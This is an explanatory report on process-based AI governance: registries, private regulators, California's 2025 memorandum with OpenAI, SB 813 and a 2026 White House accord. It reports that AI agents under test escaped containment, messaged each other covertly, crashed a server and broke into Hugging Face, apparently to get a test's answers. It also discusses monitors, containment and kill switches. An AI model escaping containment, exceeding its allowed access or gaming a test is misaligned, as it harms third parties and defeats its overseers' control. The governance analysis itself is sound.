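# Process-based governance agreements between AI developers and the public

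## What a process-based agreement is and why it is proposed for AI

A process-based governance agreement requires its parties to take certain steps but does not dictate their final decision. A company might agree to warn a regulator before it launches a product, publish its safety tests, let an auditor in, or reply in writing to people who object. After taking those steps, it may still launch the product. Environmental law, town planning and relations between states and Indigenous peoples have relied on duties like these for decades, but they are recent in artificial intelligence. In 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, who can sue on behalf of the state's people, that requires the company, among other things, to give notice before certain corporate changes.

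The companies involved are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The public cannot sign an agreement itself, so a representative such as an attorney general, a ministry or a town council signs for it. A counterparty is the person or body to whom a party owes an obligation.

A process obligation is a duty to take a step, such as notifying, consulting, reporting or undergoing an audit, whatever the decision turns out to be. A substantive rule sets what a party may or may not do, or what result it must reach. Either kind of commitment can be binding, meaning that someone other than the party that made it can enforce it, or voluntary, meaning that the party risks only its reputation by breaking it. People tend to confuse these two distinctions and assume that process obligations are weaker. For example, a court can fine a company for filing a report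 late, while a pledge never to build a certain weapon can be purely voluntary.

### Three strengths of process obligation

The weakest process obligation is a duty to disclose, which gives the counterparty information but no power to act on it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump repealed in January 2025, was largely of this kind. Developers had to tell the government when they were training a model above a set size and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Gillian Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the order did not specify which tests to run.

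A duty to consult and give reasons goes further, because the party must hear others before it decides and then explain its decision. SB 813, a California law on AI auditing, puts such a duty on the state. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency that sets criteria for auditors must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and must report the groups' findings to the legislature. The agency can still adopt criteria that the groups dislike, but the groups gain a public record that a legislator or journalist can later use to check its choices.

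The strongest procedural commitment is a duty to submit to someone with the power to refuse. A bill in the US House of Representatives from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make outside verification mandatory for the most powerful models. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that favours the bill, if a verifier found a product unsafe, a state attorney general or the US attorney general could ask a judge to stop its release. This process is entirely procedural because it names no forbidden model, but the judge's decision determines whether the product is released. Such a veto can have the same effect as a ban, and its strictness depends on who holds it and on what grounds they may use it.

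### An invented example

In an invented example, a state is choosing between two rules for a developer. The first bans the company from releasing any model that scores above 60 out of 100 on a named test of skill at breaking into computer networks. The second requires the company, before each release, to run the tests that specialists currently use, publish the results, wait 21 days and answer every objection in writing.

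Two years later the named test is out of date. Its questions have leaked into training data, so even a harmless model scores 80. The ban now blocks nearly every model, and the state will probably repeal it or start granting waivers. An outdated test can also let dangerous models through. If attackers now string together hundreds of small steps over several days, and the old test contains only short puzzles, a dangerous model may score 50 and be released legally. The release procedure still works in both cases because it refers to current tests without naming one.

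Under the ban, a model that scores 95 on a test everyone still trusts would stay in the laboratory. Under the release procedure, the company could publish the score, receive forty objections, reply to each that it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, and release the model on day 22, having complied in full. The state could close this gap by requiring a reviewer to clear each release, but the result would then depend on the reviewer. A smaller problem is that somebody has to decide which tests count as current, and if the company decides, it can pick easy ones.

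Each failure has a real counterpart. Dean Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many legal thresholds based on a model's measurable characteristics would have missed the first "reasoning" models, because much of those models' ability came from large-scale training after the initial stage, which the drafters had not foreseen. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) warn of the second failure in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, writing that private governance can produce "symbolic or ceremonial structures" that make corporate acts look legitimate but do little for the public values at stake. How often procedure is empty in practice is an empirical question, and American environmental review has a long record on whether duties to plan change behaviour.

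### Contracts and laws with gaps in them

Real contracts leave things out, and in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), the published version of his Nobel lecture, the economist Oliver Hart asks "who has the right to decide about the missing things?" In his example, a power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for its coal. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the mine may be within its rights to supply high-ash coal or to charge heavily for switching. In Hart's theory, the owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover. A developer owns its models, so it decides every matter that an agreement omits. A duty to notify leaves that right with the developer, whereas a veto gives part of it to someone else. Hart also describes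 venture-capital contracts that pass control to the investor if earnings fall below a set level. An AI agreement could similarly include a veto that takes effect only after a bad test result.

Ian Macneil, a legal scholar who wrote mainly from the 1970s on, thought that lawyers were wrong to model contracts on one-off exchanges, such as a driver buying petrol at a station she will never visit again. Most important contracts, such as those for jobs, franchises and long-term supply, are relationships that last for years. The parties work out many of the terms as they go, and their habits of give and take matter at least as much as the original text. Macneil called these arrangements relational contracts. A regulator that deals with the same few developers through one model after another has a similar relationship with them. The concept fits the public less well, because they are usually absent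 when the regulator and developers adjust the terms.

Reflexive law is the corresponding idea for statutes. Gunther Teubner proposed it in 1983 in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law*, amid widespread disappointment with the regulatory state. Reflexive law sets up and corrects the democratic procedures by which spheres such as business and family life regulate themselves. Under it, the state does not take responsibility for the results, whereas goal-driven law is meant to steer each sphere towards results the state has chosen. Erhard Blankenburg replied in *The Poverty of Evolutionism* that new procedures have repeatedly brought more substantive rules with them and have not replaced the old ones.

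### Hadfield's registries and private regulators

Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI policy has focused too much on what the rules should be. She argues that governments know little about frontier models beyond what the companies choose to disclose. An outsider can buy a car and crash-test it, or test a medical device, but cannot rebuild a frontier model to see how it works. She therefore thinks the first laws should create the bodies and procedures that will produce good rules later, and she calls such laws "constitutive and process-based rather than substantive".

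One of Hadfield's proposals is a national registry of frontier models, which she first put forward in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would report the size of each model, the data and computing power used to build it, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of. They would not have to meet any standard, and the government would keep the information confidential. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do if they fail to check that a new hire may legally work. Because businesses could not buy unregistered models, suspending a model's registration would halt its deployment, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch". The registry would therefore let officials block models as well as collect information about them, but she leaves for later what would count as "significant enough risks" to justify blocking one.

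Her other main proposal, regulatory markets, comes from work with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, present it as an answer to two problems. Legislatures cannot turn legal demands into technical ones fast enough, and when industry does so instead, people whom voters cannot remove make the value judgments. Under their plan, the government sets required outcomes, for example that a model must not raise the risk of a terrorist building a biological weapon above the risk from existing tools. Competing private regulators, licensed by the government, turn each outcome into tests and requirements, and every developer must sign up with one of them. The plan is less purely procedural than Hadfield's slogan implies, because the outcomes are substantive rules and only the way of checking whether a developer meets them is procedural.

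Hadfield concedes that the model works only if the government can regulate the private regulators. She expects this to be easier than regulating developers directly, because there would be fewer regulators than developers and the government could require the regulators' data as a condition of their licences. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, doubts that this balance between government and private regulators would last. FINRA is the private body that polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Hadfield cites it as a precedent. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman described the government's role as keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. By 1975 this approach had shown gaps, and Congress gave the SEC far more power over the private bodies' rules and penalties.

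Frazier explains this as a dilemma. A private body that can shut a firm out of its industry wields public power, so loose supervision leaves it unaccountable, while tight supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that private regulation was meant to avoid. Blankenburg made the same complaint, and Frazier supports it with ninety years of securities law. The objection is strongest where a firm that loses its certificate also loses its market. It barely applies to a registry that the government runs itself, and Frazier would leave research, testing and auditing to competing private bodies as long as the state keeps the power to coerce.

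### Ball's opt-in oversight

Ball's scheme starts from a similar premise. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between a goal-oriented order and a process-oriented one, and compares the task to writing a constitution, which sets procedures for resolving disputes but does not decide their outcomes. Hadfield would compel developers to join, whereas Ball would offer them legal protection in return for joining.

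Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies. A developer could choose to seek certification from one, which would audit it every year against its own published standards. In return, the developer would be protected from tort suits (civil claims for injury or loss) over harm that users cause by misusing its models, much as telephone companies aren't sued over fraud committed by phone. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, and the protection would never cover harm from its own internal use, such as a model that escapes from a test environment and defrauds people. Ball proposes this trade because he thinks juries are poorly suited to setting safety standards for a technology with unlimited uses.

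*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that developers would typically select and pay their certifiers, which gives the certifiers a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by getting it wrong. The same objection applies to Hadfield's private regulators, and her answer is that a regulator that loses its licence also loses its entire market share.

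Ball has a harsher version of the same answer. When the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer it certified loses protection at once, so developers should want to avoid sharing a certifier with a careless rival. That might work with many small certifiers. If most of the industry used the same one, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits on the same day, and a commission might well hesitate. Ball's scheme is also weaker than Hadfield's in that a developer confident in its lawyers can stay out.

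One version of California's SB 813, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care unless there was evidence to rebut this. Ball had suggested much the same thing as a weaker alternative to full protection. The governor signed a more limited law in September 2026. It doesn't require developers to undergo audits, and in a lawsuit over harm, the fact that a developer was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

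### Six questions for any such agreement

The same questions are worth asking about any arrangement of this type, and SB 813 shows how much the answers can differ from the headline description.

1. Who are the parties? In SB 813 they are a state agency and the auditors who want its approval. Developers, the supposed object of the exercise, owe nothing.

2. What must they do? An auditor that seeks the state's designation must document its expertise, methods and independence, and then report every year to the agency and the legislature. These are mostly duties to disclose, with one approval at the start.

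3. Who checks? The agency checks the auditors. It must consider whether an auditor avoids fees that depend on the result of an assessment, which meets part of the objection about paid referees. A client can still take its business elsewhere next year.

4. What does a breach cost? Under SB 813 the penalty is suspension or loss of the designation. A companion law, AB 1405, adds removal from a public registry and referral to the attorney general, according to the legal summary in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). If the answer for some duty is that a breach costs nothing but embarrassment, the duty is voluntary, whatever the document's title.

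5. How can a party leave? A developer leaves by not hiring an auditor. For auditors the exit closes in 2029, when nobody may sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws without registering.

6. Who disputes the arrangement? Some critics want different terms. Others deny that a signatory had standing, meaning recognised authority to act for the group in whose name it signed. (Legal standing, the right to bring a case in court, is a different thing.) Others again deny a body's legitimacy, which depends on whether the people affected have good reason to accept its right to decide. So far the pressure on SB 813 has been of the first sort, and some of it came from the governor. Nine days after signing, he ordered the agency to study placing verifiers inside frontier developers' offices, along with a "kill switch" for their models that the government could verify.

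## California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit came to control a for-profit business. In 2024, OpenAI planned to restructure as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The first version of the plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

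### Where the states' leverage came from

OpenAI is a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco, and the attorney general of each state is responsible for supervising nonprofits. The two officials could complicate OpenAI's restructuring plan and perhaps halt it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, with the public benefit corporation (PBC) under it. Jennings's office credits this change of plan to pressure from her and her California colleague, Rob Bonta, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

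OpenAI changed the plan without conceding the legal argument. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) rejected a petition's claims that it had breached a charitable trust and that the nonprofit had violated its tax-exempt status. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival company, was pressing some of the same claims in court. Bonta and Jennings never had to prove the claims, because OpenAI wanted to finish the restructuring and a court fight with two states would have delayed it even if the company had won.

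In September 2025 the two attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI about deaths that families and officials had linked to ChatGPT. Bonta told The San Francisco Standard that he would leave "the how" of making it safer to OpenAI, because he was interested in the outcome. The agreement he reached less than two months later instead covers in detail how OpenAI makes decisions and sets very few rules for what its products may do.

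California's agreement with OpenAI is the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Attorney General Bonta entered into it "on behalf of the People of the State of California" under a state law that puts him in charge of supervising charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California. The other party is OpenAI's nonprofit, which controls its public benefit corporation (PBC). Many of the promises concern the PBC's conduct, but the PBC is not a named party, so California can probably enforce them most directly through the nonprofit.

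Delaware consented separately, in a Statement of No Objection that Jennings announced the next day. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and Jennings's office took OpenAI's to be "all of humanity", most of whom cannot vote for her. Her conditions were almost the same as California's. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that includes lawyers from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and from Encode AI, matched the two documents paragraph by paragraph. Only California obtained promises that OpenAI would keep its headquarters in the state and give notice before moving them.

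### What OpenAI promised

Most of the memorandum's clauses on corporate structure are substantive rules. The nonprofit keeps control of the PBC, including the sole power to appoint its directors (paragraph 2), and the two must have an identical mission (paragraph 3). The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval before it sells major assets, changes its mission or issues new shares that carry a vote on directors (paragraph 7).

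Several of these rules have exceptions or leave room for discretion. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, Class N, which its board may give up. Paragraph 15 calls for a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board, but that board decides which of its members are independent. The directors' duties under Delaware law override the promise about headquarters. Paragraph 12, the only clause about harm to users, commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others, but it sets no standard for those measures, so almost any measure would satisfy it.

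Paragraph 14 is much firmer. When OpenAI restructured, its nonprofit and its public benefit corporation (PBC) had the same directors, except for Zico Kolter, who sat only on the nonprofit's board. The paragraph required at least one more director to sit only on that board within a year, so that more of its members would owe nothing to the PBC's shareholders.

Not For Private Gain regards paragraph 8 as the most important concession, and it is also the hardest to classify. The PBC's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. If a model looks risky and a delay would cost the company a billion dollars, the directors must ignore the billion, but they may still release the model if they think that doing so serves the mission. The clause leaves the outcome open, as a process obligation does,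 but the step it requires is mental. An outsider can confirm that the provision is in the charter, but it is much harder to find out whether the directors obeyed it, especially as a board that sees its company's success as good for humanity can treat revenue as a means to the mission.

Paragraphs 9 to 11 of the memorandum concern the Safety and Security Committee, a group of part-time directors that oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. The nonprofit's board had already set out the committee's powers in September 2024. Under the memorandum, it must remain a committee of the nonprofit, and its chair may not be a director of the PBC but may attend the PBC's board meetings. The nonprofit and the PBC must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, and send the attorney general a copy. The committee can order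 safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

The committee effectively has a veto over releases, but its members are inside OpenAI. The memorandum doesn't let the state stop a release or instruct the committee to stop one. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, so the state should find out if the committee is about to lose its veto. The state has no similar right to learn how the committee uses it.

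The next few clauses create duties towards the state or the public:

- Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress towards the mission.
- Paragraph 18 requires members of one of the nonprofit's board committees to be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC to be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations.
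- Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts to review such a transaction, and the nonprofit must pay reasonable costs.

The paragraph on the annual report requires disclosure but does not specify what the report must contain. The notice clause is more careful. A notice must include all the material facts, and an incomplete one does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not start. Paragraph 20 also covers the attorney general's costs in "making the determination", but no paragraph gives him the power to approve or refuse a transaction. In practice he would have three weeks to object, negotiate or prepare a lawsuit under his existing powers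 over charities.

### Enforcement without a stated penalty

California's main concession was in paragraph 22, where the attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring, on condition that OpenAI had given him complete and accurate information. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both parties agree in writing. This protects the state if OpenAI wants to withdraw, but it also prevents a future attorney general from cancelling the agreement alone to negotiate stronger terms.

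The memorandum specifies no fine, damages or other penalty for a missed meeting, a late notice or an overruled safety committee. It is still binding, because the attorney general can take OpenAI to court, and a judge could presumably order the company to do what it promised. Nobody else has the right to enforce it, so users, employees and members of the public, whom the nonprofit is meant to benefit, would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

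In theory, California could also impose a much heavier sanction. The attorney general's consent was conditional on OpenAI disclosing all material facts during the review, so if it withheld one, he could still object to the restructuring. But the restructuring closed in October 2025, and by March 2026 investors had put in another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The state had the most leverage just before it signed, because reversing the restructuring now would hurt many people who had nothing to do with the breach, and a court would probably look for a milder remedy.

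### The first year

On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI met the requirement in paragraph 14 by appointing Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board alone. A second watchdog assessment, the *OpenAI Report Card*, calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move, because it followed weeks of bad publicity about safety. It also notes that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. These criticisms may be right, but the objection is mainly to the number of nonprofit-only directors that the attorneys general accepted in 2025.

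There is some evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. Kolter, its chair, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging, and it is the best evidence so far that the arrangement can affect a release. In the quoted testimony, Kolter doesn't say which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or when they happened. The committee's powers date from 2024, so either of the formally requested delays could have come before the memorandum.

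It is less clear whether the committee has the capacity to do its job. Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. Yet the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring. In September it still had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff helping it oversee the PBC. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Not For Private Gain thinks this description ignores the agreement. The context may explain it, since Taylor was answering a question about staff for safety research, which the memorandum does not require the nonprofit to do. Even so, his answer leaves out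 the oversight role that the attorneys general had spent a year protecting.

OpenAI had not published an annual report when Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026. They expected the first one soon, because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. They listed eight topics it should cover, including when the committee had delayed a release, what resources the committee had, and how OpenAI defines a "safety and security" decision. That definition is basic because the phrase sets the limits of both the mission-only rule and the committee's approval right, and OpenAI has not publicly defined it. All eight topics are sensible, but paragraph 17 requires none of them. OpenAI could satisfy the wording with a general account of the good it has done, and the attorneys general would have little basis to object.

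Not For Private Gain also rated 20 commitments. It judged five compliant, eight "presumed compliant", three potentially non-compliant, one partly met and two not yet due, and it could not determine the status of the last. The eight presumed compliant include the meetings with the attorney general, the notice clause and the directors' annual training, which are the most procedural duties in the agreement. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has neglected these duties, but it performs them in private, and the state has published nothing about how often the meetings take place or what they cover. The meetings and notices inform the attorney general, but the public, on whose behalf he signed, has to trust that they happen.

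Both watchdogs are critical of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain call the restructuring "a major loss for the public", and the *Report Card* starts from the view that OpenAI was never likely to put its mission ahead of profit. They still disagree in places. The *Report Card* gives OpenAI a poor mark for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain rate the mission clause as compliant because they know of no change since then. The verdicts differ because the clause preserves the mission as it stood at the time of the restructuring, so earlier edits don't breach it.

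Not For Private Gain and the *Report Card* both point to conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain counts six of the nonprofit's ten directors before Christiano's arrival as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. The *Report Card* adds that Altman holds personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. None of this necessarily breaches the agreement, because paragraph 15 lets the PBC's board judge independence for itself.

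### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched before resuming testing three days later. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, stole internal credentials and copied private code. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying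 to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. It has since acknowledged that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning did not run on these tests.

This was the first serious test of the safety clauses, and most of them barely applied to it. OpenAI must notify the attorney general about changes of control and moves of headquarters, but the memorandum has no clause requiring it to report an escaped model. The closest is paragraph 18, which promises timely information about operations. A state official might well think that this covers agents breaking into another company, but a company lawyer could reply that the clause concerns preparation for scheduled meetings.

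Paragraph 8 has a similar gap. It restricts what the directors may consider, so an engineer who restarts a test to keep to a schedule has not obviously breached it, unless the question reached the board or the board should have made sure that it did. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI potentially non-compliant with the paragraph because of the incident, in which employees made many safety decisions, such as restarting the tests on 7 July. The coalition has a stronger argument when it asks what the directors knew, which OpenAI has not made public.

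The safety committee's powers extend to model development, so its remit covered the tests. It is not known whether anyone told the committee about the message board or the crashed server. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation into the incident. A committee of part-time directors can delay a launch, because a launch is a single event that comes before it for review. It is much less likely to catch a failure that builds up over two months inside a test environment, unless staff report the warning signs. The parties had thought carefully about share classes but had barely considered containment, so containment remained OpenAI's decision, which illustrates Oliver Hart's point about incomplete contracts.

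OpenAI says it has been open about the problem and is fixing it. In August it published a technical report on the incident and promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that on 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency when their significance was uncertain. These promises may well be sincere, and they go further on this subject than anything in the memorandum, but they are voluntary and OpenAI can revise them on its own.

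### The state's lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September. He sued on 16 November, in what Reuters called the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the People of the State of California as plaintiff and both the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the PBC as defendants.

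The suit has two legal grounds. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, and that its agents entered other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, an old doctrine against interfering with rights that a whole community shares, such as by blocking a road or polluting a river. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe tests expose companies, public bodies and people online to more danger than the tests are worth to society. Applying the doctrine to software experiments is a stretch, though the state can point to more than one victim, citing intrusions into code databases,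 informational websites and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

The state also alleges that OpenAI frustrated its investigation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The larger figure is OpenAI's own count of losses of control, not of confirmed attacks on outsiders. The state says the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has ruled on these allegations.

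California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total would be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. Either way, the court orders matter more than the penalties. At his press conference, Bonta said he wanted OpenAI to develop and test its models safely, a goal he had also stated in 2025. A judge who agreed would have to specify what safe testing requires.

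OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also pointed to the company's technical and independent reports and its strengthened safeguards, and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. He has a point about the industry, since Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain answers that those cases came from a contractor's configuration errors, whereas hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together and found unknown flaws in the company's own containment. That distinction helps the state argue that OpenAI's case was more serious, but it does less to explain why the state has sued only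 one company. California may yet sue others.

### What the suit leaves out

Neither of the suit's two claims is for breach of the memorandum. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and its introduction describes OpenAI's broken assurances to the public without mentioning the promises OpenAI made to the attorney general a year earlier. The state may still use the memorandum as evidence, but it can win without proving that OpenAI breached it.

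The attorney general's choice to sue under consumer law rather than the memorandum is understandable. He had reserved his rights in any other litigation, so he lost nothing by taking this route. Consumer law provides for penalties and the surrender of profits, while the memorandum lets him go to court but states no remedy. Consumer law also lets him sue over what OpenAI told the public, which is easier to prove than what its directors were thinking. The complaint's caption does not cite California's frontier AI law either, which holds developers to their own safety frameworks and was another possible basis for the suit.

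The suit is therefore little evidence of whether OpenAI has kept the agreement, and people on both sides could easily misread it. Bonta does not accuse the company of breaking the memorandum in either of his two claims, but this is not a finding that it complied. Nobody has yet asked a court to enforce any of the clauses, so their practical force is still uncertain.

The suit casts doubt on the value of the regular meetings. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a second-hand summary of a Politico report, quotes Bonta as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Existing contacts may have helped with that. But if his allegations are right, neither those contacts nor a subpoena produced the full list of incidents. A duty to meet and inform works well when the company wants to keep the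 regulator's goodwill, but once the two are preparing for court, the company's lawyers have strong reason to say as little as possible.

Some critics want Bonta to renegotiate. In May 2026 Teri Olle of Economic Security California, part of a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI, urged him in a statement from the Economic Security Project to "revisit his agreement" in light of evidence from the Musk trial. OpenAI would have to consent to any new terms. His best opportunity may be the company's planned sale of shares to the public, which it expects in 2027 or sooner. If the sale changed who controls the PBC or weakened the Class N shares, the nonprofit would have to give 21 days' notice and pay for the state's experts, and OpenAI would again have a deadline that an attorney general could disrupt. A sale that did neither might not require notice.

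## The White House accord with six companies, 2026

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The one-page accord concerns how developers should check their own models. It gives nobody the right to take a company to court for breaking it, whereas California can sue OpenAI if the company breaks its memorandum.

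Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg came up with the idea after talking to the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before, then circulated a draft. Huang and administration officials helped shape it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed. The companies largely wrote the terms themselves, whereas in California the attorney general could hold up OpenAI's restructuring until he accepted the terms.

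They had reasons to want a signed agreement. Models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached beyond their test environments, and in mid-September Amodei had published an essay calling on developers to slow down until safeguards caught up. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who favour stricter limits on AI.

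### Four layers of checks

The accord lists "four layers of controls and audits", and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the wording:

- The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
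- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Each of these is a process obligation. A developer could set up all four and still release any model it liked, because the accord forbids no uses, sets no level of danger at which training must stop, and does not require a company to delay a launch after a failed audit. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses a third of a model's attempts to leave its test environment, the board committee must see that the company fixes the monitoring. But the accord sets no deadline for the repair, and the company may keep testing the model in the meantime.

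The clause on hacking comes closest to a substantive rule, since it describes a result. But it is part of a duty to have controls, and the accord sets no consequence if those controls fail. The accord would not have required OpenAI to halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which it did the day before the signing, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

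The layers could still do some good. A team dedicated to checking that the monitors are switched on might well have noticed that OpenAI's reasoning monitor was not running on the tests behind the Hugging Face attack, and an outside auditor would have had a second chance to notice. The layers would have helped less on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders advised against stopping the tests, because the accord would still have left that decision to OpenAI.

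### What "morally binding" means

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" when reporters asked about its force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties, no certification process and no federal agency to supervise it. It also has no real counterparty. The companies accept responsibility for earning the trust of "customers and the public" but give neither a right to sue, and Trump's signature does not entitle the government to see an audit or delay a release.

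The accord also sets no auditor qualifications, test of independence, audit method or duty to publish, so a company may select, pay and brief its own auditor and keep the report to itself. The Institute for Law & AI had objected to this arrangement in private certification schemes, though certifiers under those schemes could at least lose their licences. California's new registration of AI auditors may fill part of the gap, but only for audits of compliance with that state's laws. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues more broadly in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

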